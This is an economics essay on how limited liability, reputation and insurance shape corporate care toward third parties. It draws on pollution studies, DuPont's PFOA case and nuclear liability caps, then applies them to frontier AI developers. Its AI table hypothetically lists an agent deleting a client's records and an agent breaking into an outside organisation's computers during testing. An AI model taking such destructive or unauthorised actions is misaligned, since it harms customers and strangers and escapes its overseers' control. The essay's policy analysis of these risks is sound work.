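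Hazardous industries seem to have used small companies in this way. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. Damages can be very large, and the delay gives firms time to arrange their affairs to avoid paying. A large company can, for example, leave the dangerous stage of production to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries. Che and Spier report that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing over risky work.

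This is evidence that firms respond to the liability cap, though it measures how they organised themselves, not how careful they were. Small firms might also have entered these industries for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. Later research has had mixed results. Brooks (2002), cited by Che and Spier, found that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of their operations in-house.

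### What firms did when the law changed

A firm near bankruptcy might neglect safety for at least three reasons. The owners may expect to escape part of any damages, they may have few future profits left to lose, or the firm may simply lack the cash. All three usually apply to a failing firm at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Changes in the law help separate them because they can alter what owners or lenders would owe without first changing a firm's cash or prospects.

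Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the effects of a US Supreme Court decision about toxic waste. Under the Superfund law, the federal Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, some regional courts had been willing to hold its parent company liable merely because the parent could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that parents were liable as operators only if they had run the polluting facility themselves. The ruling gave parents more protection in regions where the rules had been broad, but changed little where they were already narrow.

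Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes aimed at reducing pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution.

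This is good evidence for the liability cap as the explanation, because the ruling changed who would pay without directly taking cash from any plant. The effect was also concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, where the cap was most likely to matter. But it came mainly from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that such firms may have skipped pollution control to free money for more urgent needs. If so, a shortage of cash made them more willing to use their new protection.

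Lenders may also have to pay. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied a 1996 US law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up property pledged by borrowers as security. Before the law, courts in the southeastern states of the Eleventh Circuit could hold a secured lender liable if it had the capacity to influence how a borrower handled pollution. Afterwards, a lender could be held liable only if it was involved in the borrower's day-to-day affairs. Bellon compared facilities in those states with facilities elsewhere, before and after the change.

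In theory, reducing lenders' liability could either increase or reduce pollution. Lenders who face less liability have less reason to monitor borrowers, but they can also offer cheaper loans, which might leave borrowers with more money for pollution control. In Che and Spier's taxi example, making the lender pay for victims' losses raises the interest charged and gives the entrepreneur less reason to drive carefully.

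Bellon found that pollution rose when lenders were exempted from liability, and the effect was stronger for firms with more debt or a higher risk of bankruptcy. In the latest version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), investment in pollution control fell by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment. The 2021 version reported a fall of more than a third in one type of pollution control, changes to production processes, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

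The 2026 version also found that lenders exposed to more liability lent on worse terms. Reducing their liability should therefore have made borrowing easier, yet firms spent less on pollution control. This is evidence for the liability cap, and against a shortage of cash, as the main explanation, although the cap in this case limited the lender's liability. If a company's owners have little left to lose, a lender who would have to pay for the damage may insist on more care than the owners would choose.

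Texas instead tightened liability by requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or buy insurance, priced according to risk, to cover environmental costs if they went bankrupt (Ohlrogge 2023, *Down the Tubes*). Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

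Boomhower's result again points to the liability cap. Bonds and premiums cost money, so if small producers had been careless only because they were short of cash, the requirement should have made them more careless. But part of the improvement may have come from careless firms leaving the business rather than from the remaining firms becoming more careful. That would still fit Shavell's model, in which judgment-proof firms take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for the harm.

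### Polluters approaching bankruptcy

Ohlrogge tracked roughly 350 American firms before, during and after bankruptcy. All had permits under the Clean Water Act, which limits the pollutants a facility may release into public waterways. He matched each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. Violations in the two groups followed parallel trends until about four years before the bankruptcies, when the failing firms' record began to worsen. As bankruptcy approached, these firms broke their pollution limits about 50% more often than they had four or more years before it. Serious violations, in which releases were at least double the limit, rose by about 75% in the last two years before bankruptcy.

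After the firms filed for bankruptcy, violations quickly fell back to about their earlier level. They remained at that level in firms that reorganised and left bankruptcy, so a judge's supervision is unlikely to explain the drop. Violations also tended to fall a lot at facilities that changed owners. For example, a company that bought an ethanol plant from the bankrupt New Energy Corp converted it from coal to natural gas and installed new pollution controls.

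Bankruptcy changes both the owners' incentives and the firm's access to money. Creditors often replace shareholders who had almost nothing left to lose, and the creditors' new shares would lose value if the firm ran up more environmental liabilities. The firm can also stop paying many of its old debts and obtain new loans, which some firms told the court they needed to meet environmental rules.

Ohlrogge concludes that weak incentives and difficulty in raising money were the most likely causes, but does not separate their effects. Before bankruptcy, violations rose most at firms with the least capital and at those with the least cash. The recovery afterwards was also larger at both kinds of firm, but only the link with cash was statistically significant.

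Other evidence suggests that a shortage of cash matters. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills during and after years of low cash flow. In two natural experiments, spills increased when firms suddenly lost financial resources and decreased when firms gained them. Cash flow in later years had no such relationship with spills, which suggests that available cash mattered more than expected profits. However, later cash flow is only a rough guide to what owners expected at the time. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, instead compare the extra pollution of distressed oil and gas companies to gambling, because it saves money now at the risk of a large liability later.

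None of these studies isolates the effect of losing future profits, but Ohlrogge's results partly support the hypothesis that franchise value protects third parties. People who live beside a polluted river are mostly not the polluter's customers, yet they were better protected when the firm's owners had something to lose. Firms with junk-rated debt, which lenders consider risky, also broke their pollution limits more often than other firms, even if they never went bankrupt.

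Franchise value could help protect these strangers because firms that polluted could lose it under the law. Facilities have to measure and report their own releases, and managers who falsify the reports can go to prison. Inspectors visited facilities in Ohlrogge's sample about once every 2.4 years. Most fines were small, but regulators can order expensive improvements or withdraw a permit, which could force a plant to close. The coal company Alpha Natural Resources, also in the sample, agreed to pay $27.5 million in penalties and spend an estimated $200 million on better pollution control about a year before its bankruptcy. In other research, some managers also worried that a bad reputation would lead local residents to oppose their future permits. These threats matter more to owners who expect the firm to survive.

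Ohlrogge's evidence is also about firms whose owners were losing almost everything. It suggests that harm increases when the owners' stake nearly disappears, but does not imply that a very profitable firm is safer than a moderately profitable one. The results also cannot separate the effect of losing franchise value from that of losing ordinary capital, because a firm heading for bankruptcy usually loses both.

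Financial trouble does not always make firms more dangerous. Ohlrogge cites a 1989 study by Feinstein, who found no increase in safety violations at American nuclear plants as their owners' credit ratings fell. Those plants had to carry large amounts of insurance with premiums that reflected risk, so the owners bore part of the cost of carelessness regardless of their finances. Research on airlines is mixed on whether less profitable companies have worse safety records.

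Water pollution is also easier to police than rare accidents. Facilities generally report their releases at least every three months, so a firm that cuts spending on pollution control can expect a violation on record fairly soon, while one that spends less on preventing a once-in-a-century accident may have nothing to report for decades.

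## Harm to people who are not customers

The failing polluters in the previous section had little left to lose, but even a rich company that can pay any claim against it can be careless about people who do no business with it. Customers, investors and suppliers can leave or demand better terms if the company harms them, while strangers have to rely on the law or on others being angry on their behalf.

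### How customers keep a seller honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what stops a firm from cheating its customers if no court will enforce its promises. Managers in their model care only about money, and buyers can't judge a product's quality until they own it. But if the firm sells one buyer a bad product, every buyer hears about it and none trusts the firm again.

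Like the threat of closing a bank, this threat deters only a firm that earns rents, so the price must exceed the cost of making a good product.

Suppose a firm sells a million kettles a year. A good kettle costs $10 to make and a bad one $6, and they look the same in the shop. At a price of $10, an honest firm makes no profit, while a cheat makes $4 million before its customers disappear. At $12, the honest firm earns $2 million every year, which is worth $40 million today at an interest rate of 5%. The cheat earns $6 million once, worth $5.7 million today. The firm stays honest as long as

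m / r > (m + s) / (1 + r)

where m is the premium on each kettle, s is the saving from making a bad one and r is the interest rate. This simplifies to m > r × s, so a premium of just over 20 cents is enough here. (Klein and Leffler also let the cheat increase its output before buyers find out, which makes cheating more tempting.)

A firm's franchise value is the value of all its future premiums, and losing it is the penalty for cheating. Klein and Leffler credit Adam Smith with a similar idea. In 1776 he argued that goldsmiths earned high wages because people entrusted them with precious metals.

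Now suppose the firm saves the same $4 per kettle by dumping its factory's waste into a river instead of treating it. The kettles are as good as before, so people keep buying them. The firm is worth m / r if it treats the waste and (m + s) / r if it doesn't. Dumping therefore adds s / r, or $80 million, to the firm's value, regardless of its premium.

Buyers in the model leave because they can tell from one bad kettle what the next will be like. They learn nothing about the kettles from a river the firm has polluted, and the people who live beside the river may never have bought a kettle.

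Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm made what they bought. If buyers don't know, a bad product reduces sales across the whole industry, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. People who are not customers often have even more trouble finding out who harmed them, or that anyone did.

### What share prices show

If harming strangers costs a company future business, its share price should fall when investors hear the news. An event study measures this fall after removing the part explained by movements in the whole market. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. Researchers then subtract the legal penalties:

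reputational loss = fall in the firm's market value − fines − compensation

If a company's value falls by $300 million and it pays $100 million in fines and compensation, its reputational loss is $200 million. In the earlier formula for the owners' loss, the reputational loss roughly corresponds to R (lost future profits), and the fines and compensation to D.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that had broken environmental law. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each. They compared the results with the fines they could document, in 148 cases. The companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal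 penalties, leaving no clear reputational loss. Companies with larger penalties lost more value. The researchers concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis for the original period in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. In newer data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss on average, although the average legal penalty had risen.

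In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, an earlier version of the 2005 study, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) found no significant relationship between the penalty and the size of the firm, and could explain very little of the variation in penalties. If legal penalties are the main deterrent, a company whose franchise value doubles would therefore face little more deterrent to polluting.

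Companies that deceive their investors lose far more. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. Part of that fall only corrected the price, since investors had been paying for profits or assets that didn't exist. The study therefore subtracts the legal penalties and an estimate of this correction. The table shows the result for the 384 companies with enough data.

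| Source of the loss | Amount (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and shareholder lawsuits | $13.6 | 8.8% |
| Correction of inflated share prices | $37.4 | 24.5% |
| Reputational loss | $101.5 | 66.6% |

The reputational loss was over 7.5 times the legal penalties. It was also larger for companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

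Polluters and fraudulent companies differ in many ways besides who their victims are. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison by looking at both kinds of victim within British financial regulation. Between 2001 and early 2011, the country's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing about a case until it was over, so investors learned about the misconduct and the exact penalty at the same time. The study uses 40 of an initial 341 announcements, all concerning listed companies and free of leaks or other news that could confuse the result.

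In 26 of these cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example through weak controls against money laundering.

| Percentage of the company's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fines | 0.13 | 0.19 |
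| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 | None |

Companies that harmed customers or investors suffered a reputational loss more than seven times what they had to pay. Companies that harmed third parties paid higher fines on average, but their share prices rose slightly, by a statistically insignificant amount. After allowing for company size, the 2007 financial crisis and other factors, Armour and colleagues found that harming customers or investors cost a company 1.5% more of its value than harming third parties did. They argued on the economic policy website VoxEU that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

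### How the calculation can mislead

Reputational loss in these studies is what remains after researchers subtract the costs they can measure, so any error in those costs carries over into the estimate. For instance, investors react to the penalty they expect, but researchers subtract the penalty the company eventually paid. If investors expect a penalty of $300 million and the company settles for $100 million, the calculation gives a reputational loss of $200 million even if no customer leaves. In their accounting study, Karpoff and colleagues assume that investors' expectations are right on average. Errors then tend to cancel out across hundreds of companies, but they can badly distort the estimate for a single company.

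The remainder can also include costs unrelated to reputation. The accounting study counts the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls as reputational losses. A company that has to give up a profitable but illegal practice also loses the profits from it. Among the cases that harmed customers or investors, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. They found no significant difference in the reputational loss, so forgone profits probably don't explain it.

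Extra costs of this kind make a reputational loss look larger than it is, which strengthens the finding that polluters suffer none. Leaks make it look smaller, because if investors have already heard rumours, some of the fall in share price happens before the researchers start measuring. Armour and colleagues dropped 28 cases because information had come out early, and found a similar pattern when they put most of them back.

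A more serious weakness is that the third-party result rests on 14 cases. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the study could easily miss a real loss of 1%. For the average company in the full sample, worth £23.6 billion, that would be £236 million. Most of the third-party cases also involved poor controls against money laundering or failures to report trades, and investors might react differently to a company that had killed people.

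### DuPont and its neighbours' water

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, first circulated in 2017, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct one decision to take a risk at the chemical company DuPont. Such documents can show what managers knew when they made the decision, which share prices can't. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely offender, since it was large and profitable and had a reputation for responsible, long-term management.

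DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and the ground. The company's chief toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that the chemical doesn't break down and that it builds up in the body.

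In 1981 the supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in the offspring of rats exposed to PFOA. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit, but didn't tell the authorities or the people living nearby. In 1984 it secretly tested local tap water and found PFOA in it.

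DuPont's executives met that May to decide whether to give up PFOA, keep using it with pollution controls, or keep using it without them. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to continue without controls, and the company later more than doubled production.

Giving up PFOA would have put profits of $100–200 million a year at risk, worth about $1.1 billion in 1984. An incinerator to control the pollution would have cost much less, at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people and no damage to the environment. An incinerator that stopped the pollution would therefore have prevented harm worth about twenty times its cost.

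DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and the cost of medical research and monitoring. But it paid almost all of this from 2005 onwards, including $670 million in 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, the payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. Leaving reputation aside, the incinerator would have been worth buying only if the executives thought DuPont had more than a 19% chance of having to pay.

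The $1.1 billion in Teflon profits plays no part in that calculation. DuPont could expect to earn them with or without an incinerator, because its customers were getting the product they had paid for. If getting caught had immediately cost the company those profits, a 1.7% chance of getting caught would have justified the incinerator, even without damages. But the press gave PFOA serious attention only from 2003, by which time DuPont had earned most of the profits it had expected in 1984.

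Shapira and Zingales can't show what odds the executives had in mind, but they think 19% is too high because it took an unlikely series of events to expose the company:

- A local farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.
- Their lawyers obtained unguarded emails from the period before staff realised that such messages could end up in court.
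- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill.
- The lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

Four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time. This probably understates DuPont's risk of being caught, because that could also have happened in other ways.

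The evidence about the executives' thinking has gaps too. A memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales say the memo left out key details, but some attendees may have believed it. They also cite an internal description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue" as proof that the company expected large penalties. They date that remark to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so it's weak evidence of what anyone expected in 1984. The calculation shows that polluting could have been the profitable choice, but not that the executives chose it for that reason.

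DuPont's treatment of its workers fits the distinction between people who deal with a company and people who don't. Before the 1984 meeting, the company had set strict exposure limits for employees, and the executives heard that the plant was within them. The memo contains no limit for the community and no assurance that the community's water was safe. Reputation may not be the whole explanation, because employees can also sue, strike or resign, and they were easier to monitor.

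Regulators could have threatened DuPont's profits on the neighbours' behalf, but they knew little about PFOA. A 1976 law on toxic chemicals exempted chemicals already in use unless the Environmental Protection Agency had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of the evidence was in DuPont's files. When tests found PFOA in the area above the company's own guideline of 1 part per billion, DuPont raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion.

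### Which AI harms fall on customers

The same division applies to the harms that a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) might cause. Its customers are the people and businesses that use its models, and most other people have no dealings with it.

| Possible harm | Who is hurt | Would other customers have a reason to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a client company's records | Customer | Yes, it could happen to them |
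| A chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice | Customer | Yes, if they hear about it |
| A security failure exposes users' private conversations | Customers, and strangers mentioned in them | Yes |
| An employer's hiring tool, built on the model, rejects good applicants | Mainly strangers | Only if employers notice or applicants can sue them |
| A criminal uses the model to defraud pensioners | Strangers | No, the product worked as expected |
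| An agent breaks into an outside organisation's computers during testing | Strangers | Only if they fear for their own systems |
| A user gets help making a dangerous virus, which spreads | Mostly strangers | Not because of the product's quality |

Franchise value gives a developer a strong reason to prevent the first three harms, because customers can see that the same thing might happen to them. In the fraud case, the customer is the criminal and has no complaint. Honest customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards, since safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. A developer with a valuable customer base could therefore have a reason to loosen protections that mainly benefit people who are not customers.

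Victims of fraud would also struggle to find out which company's model the criminal had used. Any loss of trust would then fall on the whole industry, as with Klein and Leffler's unidentified sellers.

Some people harmed by an AI product will happen to be customers of the firm that sells it, because popular AI products have many users. But a fraud victim who cancels a $20-a-month subscription reduces the firm's revenue by only $240 a year, however much money she lost. In Klein and Leffler's model, the prospect of losing all its customers deters a firm from cheating, but the other customers leave only if they think they could be cheated too.

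Some precautions that protect customers would also protect strangers, as in the earlier calculation. Better control over AI agents makes them less likely to delete a client's files or break into someone else's computers. Strong security protects users' conversations and makes the model harder for criminals to steal. But blocking requests for help with a virus does little to improve the product for paying customers, so the developer needs some other reason to do it well.

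### When others punish harm to strangers

Customers, employees and investors may punish a company for harming strangers. Some may object on moral grounds. Others may see the accident as a warning, since a developer that can't control an agent during testing may not be able to control the one it sells. This second reaction could be strong, but its strength depends on what the accident implies about the product. A developer might lose more business over a minor break-in that revealed a common fault than over a huge fraud that revealed none.

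Shapira and Zingales cite evidence that consumers turn against companies after pollution scandals. The environmental event studies suggest that, on average, such reactions cost companies too little to show up in share prices. Both can be true if only a few customers leave, or if most soon return. A company that sells mainly to other businesses is also harder to boycott. DuPont did not sell Teflon directly to the public, and many people who use an AI model through another company's product may not know who developed the model.

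Shapira and Zingales think that a company's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the harm, the news spreads, people believe it, and enough of them are willing to act on it. They conclude that the threat of losing its reputation deters a company best when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. The harm from a chemical that raises the risk of cancer over decades is none of these, but an AI agent that shut down a hospital would probably cause harm that meets all three conditions.

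Employees sometimes act when customers do not. A 3M employee reported concerns about PFOA to the regulator, which led 3M to announce that it would stop making the chemical. The announcement also helped the farmers' lawyer work out what DuPont had been releasing. But DuPont responded by making PFOA itself, and none of its employees went to the regulator. One later admitted keeping quiet to protect the pay that supported his family. DuPont was the largest employer in the area, so its staff risked more by speaking out than people who can easily find similar work elsewhere, as many AI researchers can.

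Investors seem less likely to object, because they share in any profit from harming strangers. Managers may not suffer much. Shapira and Zingales found that press coverage of PFOA did not name the business executives involved in DuPont's decision. Of the company's 29 directors in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003. Its chief executive for most of the 2000s, when the scandal broke, later chaired the board of Bank of America.

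Even a clear backlash might be too small to change a company's decision. In the earlier example of an accident that hurt strangers, the firm lost 4% of its future profits and refused to buy the safety measure. Customers would have had to take away 32% of those profits to make the measure worth buying. Armour and colleagues found a reputational loss of only 2.3% even when customers or investors were the victims, and the accounting frauds suggest a loss of roughly 25%. But the accident in the example did $400 billion of harm, far more than the misconduct in any of these studies, and nobody knows how customers would react to harm on that scale.

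## Catastrophes too large to insure or compensate

Insurance can make a firm take account of harm too large for it to pay for. A firm that has to insure against a disaster pays a premium every year, whether or not the disaster happens, and the premium may fall if the firm makes the disaster less likely. But this works only if someone will sell the insurance, and private insurers refuse to cover a risk if the possible loss is too large or its probability too uncertain. The worst accidents that frontier AI could cause are probably uninsurable.

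### How a premium rewards care

Suppose a company has assets of $2 billion and no franchise value. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm to strangers. A safety measure costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. If the company is uninsured, the measure saves its owners only $10 million a year on average (0.5% of $2 billion), so they refuse it.

If the law requires the company to insure the full $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss is $200 million a year without the measure and $100 million with it. The company then gains $50 million a year by adopting the measure.

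This depends on the insurer knowing whether the company has taken the measure. A flat premium of $200 million would create the same moral hazard as flat-price deposit insurance. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by inspecting their customers, adjusting premiums and having customers pay part of any loss.

A premium also affects managers who don't believe in the danger. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, a form of the winner's curse. Insurance replaces a very uncertain future cost with a certain present one, so even a manager who thinks the chance of an accident is zero has to pay the $200 million premium.

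### Price, timing and capital

An insurer first needs some idea of what to charge, and a 1981 study of nuclear power suggests that insurers can get one without a long record of accidents. By working backwards from premiums, the study found that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once every 400 years of operation. The estimate in the leading government study was once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a review of actual incidents in 1992 showed that the insurers had been closer.

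Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Many stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised, but very bad at pricing those they haven't thought of.

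AI developers have no stable record of losses for insurers to use. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, assumes that investors who took on part of the risk would want to be paid 10–14% of the money they put up each year to cover an expected annual loss of 2%. Most of that price would be a charge for uncertainty and for tying up capital. Unless that charge also depended on safety, the price would fall less than it should when a developer became safer.

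Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a year. The insurer expects ten fires a year, costing $3 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. A flood that destroys every house once in a thousand years also causes an average loss of $3 million a year, but the insurer needs $3 billion to pay its customers when the flood comes.

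AI accidents could resemble the flood, because many companies build products on the same few models and a single fault could affect them all. Insurers may also miss connections between different risks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, cyber insurance claims rose because criminals took advantage of people working from home, while businesses closed by lockdowns filed claims too.

Even a well-understood risk can be too large for the available capital. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance against property damage and liability, usually by combining several policies. American property and liability insurers had a combined surplus (assets minus what they expect to owe) of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. That surplus already backs other coverage, which Trout estimates at $30–45 trillion by assuming that annual premiums are 2–3% of the amount insured.

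In the earlier example of an accident that did $400 billion of harm to strangers, $20 billion of insurance would pay for 5% of the harm. The $50 trillion catastrophe would be about 45 times the entire surplus. Investors outside the insurance industry could add capital, but according to the AI Frontiers commentary, they would probably provide only $350–500 million at first. The commentary also notes that they would probably lose this money just as their shares in AI companies were falling.

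### What insurers cover for AI

Until recently, few insurance policies mentioned AI. In 2025, according to Trout, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI failures seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Where a policy was unclear, courts were likely to favour the customer.

Insurers have since begun to remove this cover. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. This is the ordinary business policy that covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", the exclusions apply to any system that is trained on data and can create content,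 including text and computer code. The main products of every frontier AI developer fit that definition.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of these exclusions. Some insurers have gone further, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, with "absolute" exclusions that remove all cover if a loss involves the use or development of AI. Others have started to offer explicit AI cover, although the law firm Fenwick says exclusions are more common. Jones Day (2026) says a company may still be able to claim on other policies, such as cyber insurance or insurance for professional mistakes. These accounts come largely from lawyers who advise on insurance disputes, and they don't show what share of policies now exclude AI.

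The exclusions give a rich developer more reason to prevent an accident, because without insurance it has to pay for one itself. If a developer can't pay, its victims bear the extra loss.

The new exclusions change little for catastrophes because insurers barely covered them before. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payment for any one claim.

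For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies. Even the financial threshold is five times the most insurance that a company can buy.

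### How nuclear power solved part of the problem

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover nuclear reactors, and electricity companies largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some compensation for the public and limits what the industry has to pay. After a severe release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

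The money comes in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for an accident at one reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the plant where the accident happens | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Levy after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge on the levy | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
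| Any further damage | Congress decides whether and how to pay | No set amount |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with the surcharge. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full levy would take over six years.

The average plant paid only about $1.5 million in 2025 for the first layer of cover, which is $500 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers send engineers to inspect plants and charge more for those they consider dangerous. Trout reports that their ratings broadly agree with the regulator's findings. But after inflation, the insurers offer little more cover than in 1957, so almost all the growth in compensation has come from the levy.

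No American accident has used the second layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

### Did the cap make operators less careful?

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of harm to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays the same levy per reactor as every other company, about 1% of the harm. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that this sharing leaves operators with no financial reason to consider the specific dangers of their own plants.

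A nuclear operator still has a reason to prevent accidents, because an accident also destroys its own property. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost an estimated $1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. The owner also had to buy electricity elsewhere, and state regulators stopped letting it earn a return on the plant. An operator that prevents meltdowns to avoid such losses also protects its neighbours.

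Once a meltdown has begun, the operator's interests and the public's diverge. Suppose stronger containment would reduce the harm to the public from $100 billion to $20 billion. Both amounts exceed the cap on the operator's liability, so the containment would not reduce what the operator owes. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (2000), in *Capping Environmental Liability*, make this point about accidents that escalate. These amounts are plausible, since the Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public.

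How the industry shares the levy may matter more than the levy's size. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled how quickly an electricity company would install a safety system that cut the annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. The government had made the system compulsory but set no deadline, and waiting made it cheaper. Under the levy of the time, $5 million per reactor, the company would wait 3.81 years. Raising the levy to $65 million shortened the wait to only 3.58 years. But if installing the system also cut the company's share of that $65 million levy by 30%, the wait fell to 1.65 years.

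Sharing a levy equally can still encourage operators to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the industry relied on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute told the company's board and the federal regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs. Trout considers the institute very effective, but says it also depended on peer pressure and the threat of government action.

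Dubin and Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth $60 million a year per reactor to the industry before Congress raised it in 1988, and $21 million afterwards. They inferred the expected harm above the cap from the premium for the first layer of insurance and an expert estimate of the worst accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report that this method treated insurers as paying only for small accidents, when they pay the first part of the bill for any accident. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

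The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) put the figure at only about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimate was based on an accident causing $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years. Multiplying those figures gives an expected cost of $15,000 a year, and the published explanation doesn't account for the difference.

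None of these numbers deserves much confidence. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2002, Anthony Heyes called both his own estimate and the one it corrected unreliable at best. Both assume that insurers know the true probability of an accident, but he thinks nobody does. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

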